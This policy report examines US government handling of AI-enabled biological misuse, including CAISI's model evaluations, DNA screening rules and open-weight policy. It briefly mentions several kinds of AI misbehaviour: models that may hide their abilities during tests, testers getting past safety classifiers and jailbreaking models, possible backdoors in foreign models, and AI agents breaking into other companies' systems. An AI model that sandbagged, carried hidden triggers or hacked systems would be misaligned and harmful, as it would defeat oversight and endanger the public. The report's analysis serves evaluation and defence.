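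Others think the sceptics overestimate how much skill an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But those novices rarely completed the whole sequence, and if people can learn this skill from the internet, AI is not the cause of the danger.

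Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, claiming that models can already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". The trial does not directly refute this, because its participants were mostly students earning an hourly wage, and a determined attacker might persist longer. But it shows why evidence that a model can give correct guidance is not enough, because someone still has to ask the right questions, recognize the right answers and follow them. Brent and McKelvey themselves want better tests that cover the steps on which success depends.

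Uplift in a laboratory would not translate directly into more attacks either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. This is a judgement, but a doubling would be serious. The 2025 trial almost certainly ruled out a fivefold effect for the models of that time.

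*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a blog post on biosecurity and science, summarizes another defence of written tests. Defenders admit that the tests have many faults, including that a model may hide its ability or that testers may fail to bring it out. They argue that testers can still repeat the tests quickly for every new model before release, and that missing a real biological danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to act on uncertain evidence, but it is an argument from precaution, which Vance had dismissed in Paris, and it is hard to reconcile with a promise to focus on demonstrable risks.

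METR's post accepts the precautionary argument for safeguards and advises companies to build them before a trial shows an urgent need. Under its advice, companies could release a model before the next trial only if they could still tighten its safeguards afterwards, a condition that open-weight models cannot meet.

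## What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested

When Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025, two of his three examples of risks it should concentrate on were biosecurity and chemical weapons. Since then CAISI has written mostly about cyber-attacks and about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Developers of American models say it has also tested those models for biological risks, but it has not published the results. The clearest biological result it has published, in July 2026, shows how readily a Chinese model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

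In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match. Its assignment has not changed, and the remit on NIST's CAISSI page still includes the 2025 sentence about "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples.

### Voluntary agreements and security agencies

CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The xAI agreement could matter for biosecurity because the company had not published an assessment like those of Anthropic,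 OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2025.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Measuring biological ability requires such versions, because a model's refusal to answer a question does not show whether it knows the answer. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not disclose how many covered biology or chemistry.

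NIST is a standards body with little experience of weapons, so CAISI also relies on specialists from other agencies. They meet in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. Its first members came from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and NIH, and it covered chemical and biological security among other subjects. Under the 2026 agreements, specialists from across government can take part in evaluations, including in classified settings.

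CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so its publications may understate how much biological testing the government does. Congress and the public could not tell from those publications whether this is the case.

CAISI appears to have far less money than its British counterpart. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024, while Mint put the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million in 2026. The figures are from different years, and the American one leaves out whatever other agencies spend on testing. But with a budget of that size, CAISI would probably struggle to fund a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, for each important new model.

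### The unfinished guidance on misuse

The AI Safety Institute had also been writing advice for developers on managing the risk that people would misuse their models. It published a second draft, NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes that draft but no final version. NIST has since published AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. Both could improve biological testing indirectly, but neither is about a particular kind of weapon.

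In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each measured uplift against a different baseline. A final version of AI 800-1, though voluntary, could have made their conclusions easier to compare by recommending a single baseline. Without it, companies also had no official guidance on how much biological testing was enough, so they continued to decide that for themselves.

### Biological tests of American models

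The US AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published reports that covered both biological and cyber capabilities. NIST lists no comparable report on an American model since Lutnick reorganized the US institute.

Most public evidence about CAISI's biological work comes from the developers. Anthropic left the chemical tests of Claude Opus 4 to the British and American institutes. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had given both institutes early access to GPT-5, and that both had evaluated its biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. Within months of its creation, CAISI had therefore done at least some of the work that Lutnick had assigned to it.

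OpenAI and Anthropic described the collaboration more fully in September 2025. According to OpenAI, CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, while the UK institute had tried to get past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic had let both organizations test the classifiers it uses to block questions about weapons. The organizations found ways around early versions, and Anthropic changed the system in response.

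These accounts are limited because each company chose what to disclose about its own product. But both companies admitted to flaws that outsiders had found, and the joint work led to repairs and taught the companies more than they could have learned by checking their own safeguards. The accounts describe British biological testing more fully than American testing, because OpenAI's main example from CAISI concerned computer security.

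### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. Trump told it to evaluate them in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, and that September it issued its first such report, on three models from the company DeepSeek.

| Model and date of evaluation | Main subjects of the published findings | Result on biological or chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | None among the main findings |
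| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Overall capability | None among the main findings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall capability, cost | None among the main findings |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall and cyber capability, security, safeguards | Biology: willingness to answer and level of detail. Chemistry: none |
| Kimi K3, 2026, with UK AISI | Cyber capability, safeguards | None among the main findings |

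CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that, for the first report, CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American systems on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the main conclusion, that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST also warned that security weaknesses and censorship might endanger developers, consumers and national security. The main findings did not mention weapons, though evaluators who wanted to show that a foreign model was dangerous might have been expected to lead with them.

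The next two reports were chiefly about the race between the United States and China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes that model, from Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* relays a similar assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. These results are useful to businesses choosing a model and officials following Chinese progress. They show little about biosecurity, except that Chinese models were approaching abilities that American developers had considered dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

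GPQA, a general science benchmark that CAISI uses regularly, has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with doctorates. It tests broad scientific knowledge, not the practical troubleshooting ability that the Virology Capabilities Test measures.

### The biology result for GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI published a result on biological misuse in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment examines an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June and that CAISI thought was probably the most capable of its kind at the time.

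CAISI put a private set of "sensitive biological queries" to GLM-5.2 and other models, both directly and with publicly known jailbreaks. It used other AI models to judge how many answers fully complied with the request. Because a model may agree to help but give a vague answer, CAISI also measured detail by counting how many of the relevant keywords for each question appeared in the answer.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so it was moderately resistant to them.

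CAISI cautions that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that answered every question at length and in the expected terms, but wrongly, would look more dangerous than one that gave a single correct answer and refused the rest. The test measures safeguards, so estimating the risk would also require a measure of ability. The closest one in the report is GPQA, a general science test on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 is as close to the American models in hazardous biology as it is in general science, its weaker refusals are a real concern. But nearly all leading models now do well on GPQA, so similar scores could hide large differences in more specialized work.

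CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any additional safeguards that their developers run, such as classifiers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, where the results might have been different. That is the right way to study an open-weight model that anyone can download, but the comparison does not show whether Z.ai protects its own customers less well than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

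The test probably understates how much GLM-5.2 would answer for someone determined to misuse it. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The report includes no test on chemical weapons.

The UK institute then joined CAISI to assess Kimi K3, a later Moonshot AI model. The joint findings that NIST highlights are about cyber-attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The UK institute has its own biology and chemistry questions, so the partners could have tested for weapons risks. They may have done so without publishing the results. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

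### The June order and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Trump gave the security agencies a larger part in testing, but his aim was cybersecurity. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

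The order does not mention biology, so a model could become a covered frontier model because it is good at breaking into computers, but not because it could help someone make a virus. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the most advanced general-purpose models tend to be strong at both, and government specialists could presumably run other tests once the government has access. A specialized biological design tool would be much less likely to qualify. The order does not name a role for CAISI, though the agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

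Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's finding that month about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers played any part in the suspension, though it had given officials a possible reason to worry about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass its safeguards, a problem it considered narrow. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, these safeguards were meant to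 limit certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding vulnerabilities in software.

The explanation comes from the company, not the government, so officials may have had other concerns. Still, cybersecurity is the only specific reason that has emerged, and it matches the priorities of the order Trump had just signed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that both models returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

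The suspension made the American system look less voluntary than it does on paper. CAISI cannot require a developer to submit a model for biological testing, but the government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. This gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with CAISI, whatever their agreements require.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump sought commitments from AI companies. Six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend. They also promised to try to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended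 ways.

None of the reported terms mentions biological weapons. An auditor could still read the first promise as covering them, because a developer that trains a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons does not intend it to answer them. But such an audit would check only whether the safeguards work. It would not need to establish what the model could do without them, which is what CAISI was meant to learn from its access to unguarded models.

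On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. None of them runs a health agency or has biosecurity as a main responsibility, although Clayton oversees agencies that follow foreign weapons programmes. Trump described the force's task as keeping the United States ahead and dealing with companies, consumers, religious organizations and other groups. As reported, the announcement leaves biological testing with CAISI and the agencies in TRAINS.

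### The dispute over publishing results

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Trump's June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

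Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected. In a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and cited its work on DeepSeek as an example. He also thought that the NSA and CAISI should work together. His letter was about cybersecurity and competition with China, and did not mention biological weapons.

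The pause, if it happened as reported, was either short or incomplete. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the summary on 17 July. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. All three reports cover Chinese models, so officials may have continued to hold back reports on American ones. But CAISI had not been publishing separate reports on American models before June, so it is hard to tell what the instruction changed.

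There are good reasons to keep some biological results secret. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model gives the best help, or which part of the work it is good at. Published test questions lose their value because developers may train on them. Companies might also share less with CAISI if they expected it to publicize every weakness.

However, with this much secrecy, outsiders cannot tell a thorough programme from a neglected one. CAISI could have run biological tests in most of its 40 evaluations or in very few, and the public record would look much the same. This is a particular problem because CAISI has to promote American companies as well as test them, so a critic could suspect it of avoiding results that would embarrass them. CAISI could answer that suspicion, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing how many models it has tested for biological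 and chemical risks, the type of test and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The British institute has gone further, publishing average scores for models and human experts while keeping the questions private. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that it, too, can describe a biological test in general terms.

CAISI would also have to decide which biological dangers to test for first. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and elsewhere have proposed that evaluators focus on capabilities that could lead to pandemic-scale harm, and test for them before a model is released. They drew on decades of debate among biologists about which experiments are dangerous enough to need special oversight. This focus would suit an agency with limited money, because it could spend less time on questions whose answers are already in textbooks. It would also reduce the burden on ordinary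 biology, most of which has no connection with pandemics.

Many plausible attacks would fall outside such a programme. Anthrax does not normally spread from one person to another, and the toxin abrin does not spread at all, but OpenAI chose both for its test of novices. Chemical weapons, which are on Lutnick's list, cannot cause a pandemic either. If CAISI adopted the proposal, it would still need a way to check for smaller attacks, which may be easier for a novice to carry out. Prioritising pandemics makes most sense for expensive tests, such as laboratory trials and long evaluations by specialists. Cheaper written tests could cover the other attacks.

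## The biosecurity provisions of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick reorganized CAISI, the Trump administration published its plan for winning what it described as a race for global dominance in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals. Many are meant to speed up development, for example through faster permits for data centres. The plan discusses biological weapons in two passages at the end of the third pillar. The first covers testing advanced AI models for national security risks, and the second, which ends the plan, is headed "Invest in Biosecurity".

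The two passages contain six distinct actions, one of which appears word for word in both. None has a deadline or a stated amount of funding, although the passages use the word "invest".

Misuse is more prominent in the introduction, signed by presidential advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. It sets out three principles for the whole plan: AI should benefit American workers, it should be free of ideological bias, and the government should stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology while watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Watching for unforeseen risks is a precautionary aim, although the introduction also quotes Vance's Paris speech against onerous regulation. The plan gives biology its own passage, but directs NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

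### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

The first biosecurity action, which has the strongest verb in either passage, was to "require" all institutions that receive federal money for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust sequence screening and customer checks. The White House also wanted a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Under the 2024 Framework, suppliers had simply declared that they complied.

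Biden's AI order had already made buying screened DNA a condition of life-science grants, and Trump had renewed the condition in his May 2025 order on biological research. Trump's advisers therefore kept part of a Biden order that they accused, elsewhere in the plan, of foreshadowing an "onerous regulatory regime". They did not bring back the order's requirement that AI developers report their tests for dangerous capabilities.

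The plan set no date for the screening rules. OSTP issued them on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's May 2025 order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers now need certification, NIST will test their screening, and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding. These measures largely provide the enforcement the plan called for, though the policy will not take full effect until October 2027.

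The policy is narrower than the plan in that it covers recipients of federal life-science funding, while the plan referred to scientific research in general. Read literally, the plan would also have covered an engineering institute that used synthetic DNA but had no life-science grant. Such institutes are probably uncommon, so the narrower scope may make little practical difference.

### Sharing data on suspicious customers

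For the second action, the White House told OSTP to "convene" government and industry to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data to help them identify "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". This is the only action in the biosecurity passage with a single named leader, but its verb is weaker because OSTP could hold meetings without producing a system that anyone used.

Each supplier sees only its own orders, so a customer who divides a dangerous sequence among several companies might not alarm any of them. The action responds to this gap. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commentary, proposed that NIST appoint a third party to run a central database. Suppliers would report suspicious orders to it but could not look up what customers had bought from their competitors. This would protect customers' privacy and reduce the work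 for each supplier. The commentary said that Congress would probably have to pay for the database.

Her proposal goes further than the plan's wording requires. Suppliers could satisfy that wording by sharing a list of customers they had refused, but the list would miss someone who looked honest to every supplier. Catching that person would mean comparing the orders themselves.

It is unconfirmed whether OSTP held the meetings. The November 2026 policy requires suppliers' screening systems to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which might reveal some patterns across companies. But an order that looks harmless on its own would not be flagged. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attackers could still split their orders.

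### Testing models for weapons risks

Only the third biosecurity action, to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations", also appears in the passage on advanced models. The White House wrote there that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyber-attacks and the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons".

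Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" in June had not included radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or explosives. The White House also dropped his standard of proof by referring to risks that "may" arise "in the near future", which nobody had yet demonstrated. That wording described the evidence on biology more accurately in July 2025, when Active Site's laboratory trial was still under way.

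The White House gave another reason for testing American models. It argued that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, the government can test an American company's model to prepare for a Chinese model of similar ability, without treating the company as the threat. The government might have little time to prepare, since CAISI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

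CAISI was to evaluate advanced systems "in partnership with" their developers, so the tests remained voluntary. It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, as Lutnick had already announced. Hopkins saw a danger that a foreign model might appear safe in tests and later, following hidden instructions, give a scientist a more dangerous biological design than the one requested. This scenario is speculative, but it is one way the search for backdoors could matter for biosecurity, though the White House did not make that connection.

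The remaining action was to "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" at NIST, CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the intelligence agencies. Hopkins pointed out that a good biological test also needs people who know biology.

| Action | Who leads | Earlier policy it drew on | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require screened DNA and enforce the rule | Nobody named | Biden's AI order, the 2024 Framework and Trump's May 2025 order | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
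| Convene suppliers and officials on data sharing | OSTP | The 2024 Framework, which had not fully dealt with split orders | Meetings unconfirmed, gap still open |
| Build, maintain and update evaluations | CAISI, security agencies and research institutions together | Work of the US AI Safety Institute | Under way; CAISI has a private set of biology questions |
| Evaluate advanced models with developers | CAISI | Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI and CAISI's June 2025 remit | Under way; number of biological tests not public |
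| Evaluate adversaries' AI systems | CAISI | CAISI's June 2025 remit | Several reports on Chinese models, one with a biology result |
| Prioritize recruitment of AI researchers | Several agencies | Not clear | Unconfirmed |

Only the first action imposes a duty on anyone outside government, and that duty falls on institutions that take federal research money. Even if agencies carried out all six actions, no AI developer would have to test a model for biological risks or add a safeguard. Biden had tried to control both the models and the materials, while Trump's plan imposed requirements only for the materials and relied on cooperation for the models.

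The emphasis on "frontier" systems also leaves out most biological design tools, which are too small to qualify. Hopkins wanted CAISI to choose which of these tools to test based on their training data and other features as well as their size. Her main example was Evo 2, the largest such model at the time, which took about 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations to train. That is more than 20 times Biden's reporting threshold for biological models but less than a fortieth of his threshold for general ones. The plan has no separate threshold for biology, so CAISI could decide whether to include such a model.

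### Where the text came from

Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, and the government then asked the public for advice. Some of the most detailed advice on biology came from Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted that March. Writing for an administration that disliked regulation, they agreed that it should avoid "excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks". They addressed their requests to the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent", in case the institute did not survive. Under a heading that described biosecurity as "a Good Investment", they argued that the DNA companies that screen their orders are also market leaders, and that a loss of public trust would make American AI companies less competitive.

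They made four main requests:

- The AI Safety Institute or its successor should develop ways to test models for biological risks and work towards standards. The White House adopted the testing and gave it to CAISI. It did not adopt their advice to put risks of mass casualties first, or mention a biosecurity standard.
- The government should invest in good scientific data and computing power. The White House adopted much of this, including continued support for a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and AI models.
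- It should "preserve and reaffirm" the 2024 Framework. The White House kept the purchasing requirement but not the Framework, which was already due for revision or replacement.
- It should train people who understand both AI and biology. The plan has several measures on AI skills, but in the evaluation passage the White House asked only for AI researchers.

Hopkins later described several provisions, including the one on screening, as among the centre's main recommendations. The provisions do resemble those recommendations, but that does not show that officials copied them. In March the centre had asked the White House to keep a system that relied on suppliers' own declarations. By July the White House wanted enforcement, and Hopkins noted that this part mirrored Trump's May order. The plan does not credit the centre, but this does not settle whether officials used its recommendations, because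 the centre had allowed the government to reuse its comment "without attribution".

NTI had asked the White House to strengthen the Framework, not just keep it, so its advice was closer to the final wording on screening. Like NTI's comment, the plan presents screening as the answer to attackers who use AI to make pathogens. But many biosecurity specialists held this view, so the similarity is weak evidence that any one comment was decisive.

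The industry's advice on biology partly overlapped with the centre's. Hopkins and colleagues, citing the Frontier Model Forum's comment, wrote that leading developers saw a desperate need for people with expertise in both AI and subjects such as biology. OpenAI and Google had also asked the White House to override state AI laws. In the plan, the White House offered them less. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money but not to interfere with "prudent laws".

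The Johns Hopkins proposals included guidance that would extend the government's oversight of dangerous biological research to work done on computers, in both public and private laboratories. The plan contains nothing similar, and in July 2026 OSTP exempted most computational design from its new research rules. The proposals also called for the institute to certify independent evaluators, so that it would not have to test every model itself. The White House instead promised guidelines, research on measurement, and meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers could compare their methods.

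### More biological data, and who may use it

Much of the plan's material on biology does not concern weapons. In the first pillar, the White House called high-quality data a "national strategic asset" and set out to create the world's largest scientific datasets for AI. It directed a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across agencies, to recommend minimum quality standards for the data used to train AI models, including biological data. It also told the council to "explore" a programme to sequence the complete genomes of life on federal lands, partly because the results would help train future biological models. It is unconfirmed whether either project has produced anything.

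Hopkins and colleagues had identified shortages of good data and computing power as two of the main obstacles to using AI in biology. Better data could help scientists predict how viruses will mutate and design vaccines sooner. But the same data on how a virus spreads or escapes immunity might also help an attacker use a model to design a more dangerous virus.

The White House did not discuss this problem in its two passages on weapons or its passage on data. It asked federally funded researchers to disclose only "non-sensitive" datasets and proposed secure computing facilities for "restricted" federal data. It did not say whether data could count as sensitive because they would help someone make a pathogen. The genome programme would cover "all biological domains". These include bacteria, some of which cause disease, but perhaps not viruses, which biologists do not usually assign to a domain.

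Hopkins recommended that the programme either leave out pathogens that could cause epidemics or protect the data on them. She favoured tiered access, in which most data stay open, some require users to prove their identity, and the most dangerous are available only to accredited researchers. GISAID, an international database of influenza viruses, provides a precedent because it checks who its users are. Tiered access would let vaccine researchers continue their work, but it would slow them down, and small groups might find accreditation hardest to obtain. Somebody would also have to decide which data were dangerous, sometimes before anyone knew what a model could learn from them.

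Control over data matters most for open-weight models, which the plan also promotes. Hopkins warned that leaving dangerous data out of such a model achieves little if the data are public, because users can add them through further training. The UK AI Security Institute raised the same concern in its October 2026 study of protein models. Hopkins therefore wanted CAISI to set standards for risky datasets before the government encouraged wider use of open biological models.

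The US government has paid more attention to foreign access. Hopkins cites a Justice Department programme that restricts adversaries' access to bulk genomic data, and concerns that China uses other countries' public datasets while closing its own. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two bills that members of Congress introduced in September 2026 to protect biotechnology and its data from malicious actors. One would treat systems that hold genetic data as critical infrastructure. These measures could stop a hostile state from stealing a dataset, but they would not stop an American laboratory from publishing data that anyone could use to train a dangerous model.

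The White House also wanted agencies to invest in automated "cloud" laboratories for biology and other fields. These laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, which saves legitimate researchers time and makes up for a shortage of skilled staff. But Active Site's trial suggested that a lack of practical skill is still a serious obstacle for novices, and a cloud laboratory can supply some of that skill. The plan does not require operators to verify customers and the samples they send in, or to record every experiment, all of which Hopkins wanted in place before the government built a national network.

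The administration promoted AI in science faster than it produced the screening rules. It launched the Genesis Mission four months after the plan, while OSTP took more than fifteen months to issue the screening policy. Announcing a research programme is easier than writing a rule, so the comparison is a little unfair, but for over a year the government promoted more powerful biological AI without the safeguard it had promised.

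### Praise, delay and the lack of a law

Biosecurity specialists were mostly pleased that the plan mentioned their subject. Hopkins thought it "quite important" that the White House had recognized screening as a defence against AI-enabled threats. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also cites the plan with approval and supports wider screening requirements. Supporters of screening could now hold the administration, which had made a point of rejecting AI safety rules, to a written commitment.

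The action plan is not a law, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* calls its goals "nonbinding". Agencies still needed legal powers and money from elsewhere, and nobody could sue them for ignoring a recommendation. For screening, agencies could attach conditions to their grants, and a separate presidential order directed them to do so, but the rules were still late. CAISI, however, began publishing its assessments of Chinese models within about two months of the plan. A recommendation seems to have been enough where an agency was already doing similar work.

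Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, wanted Congress to write screening into law so that it would not change with every administration. The delay over the following year supported that case. As late as September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government's page on the old rules, still carried a notice that their replacement was coming. That month, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* said the administration had "largely" stopped paying attention to biosecurity after promising new screening rules. This was fair about screening but too sweeping about biosecurity as a whole, because OSTP had published its policy on dangerous research in July.

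The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, as did national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the organizers, presents the range of signatories as evidence of broad support. The AI executives were asking for legal duties on DNA suppliers, not on themselves. That does not make the request wrong, but it matches the plan, which makes checks on materials compulsory and checks on models voluntary.

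OSTP's November policy addressed the complaint about delay but not the one about law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, and that a future president can revise it. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The plan had also called for investment without naming a sum.

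The White House also wrote that, as the screening rules matured, it would be "essential to work with allies and partners" on international adoption, but it did not make this an action or assign it to an agency. Working with allies alone would not be enough, since ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. ChinaTalk wanted the United States to raise screening in its AI talks with China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted to sell in the United States. That incentive is weaker while the rules cover only customers with federal money, and it does not apply to suppliers with no American customers.

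## Open-weight models: official promotion and biological misuse

The Action Plan discusses open-weight models near the beginning, in its pillar on innovation, and biological weapons at the end. The White House promised to encourage open-weight models, partly for commercial reasons and partly to compete with other countries for influence. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards, including those against biological misuse.

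In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived online by AGORA, the White House argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and that academics need them for rigorous experiments. It wrote, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values". It said such models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. The decision to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer", but the government should create "a supportive environment".

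The passage recommends actions on computing power, research and wider adoption, but does not mention misuse. The two passages on weapons do not mention open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

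### From monitoring to promotion

The support was less of a break with Biden's policy than it looked. Biden's AI order had asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study open-weight models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict the models for the time being.

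NTIA considered only "marginal" risks, meaning those greater than the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models that people could already download. On biological and chemical weapons, NTIA thought open models might help more people because they are easy to obtain, alter and pass on. But it found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help than the internet did. That finding is now out of date, at least for written work, because the UK AI Security Institute has measured a large effect of models on the laboratory protocols that novices write.

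NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, set thresholds for action, and restrict access to models if the evidence justified it. It also saw a flaw in waiting for evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and might prove a model dangerous only after its release.

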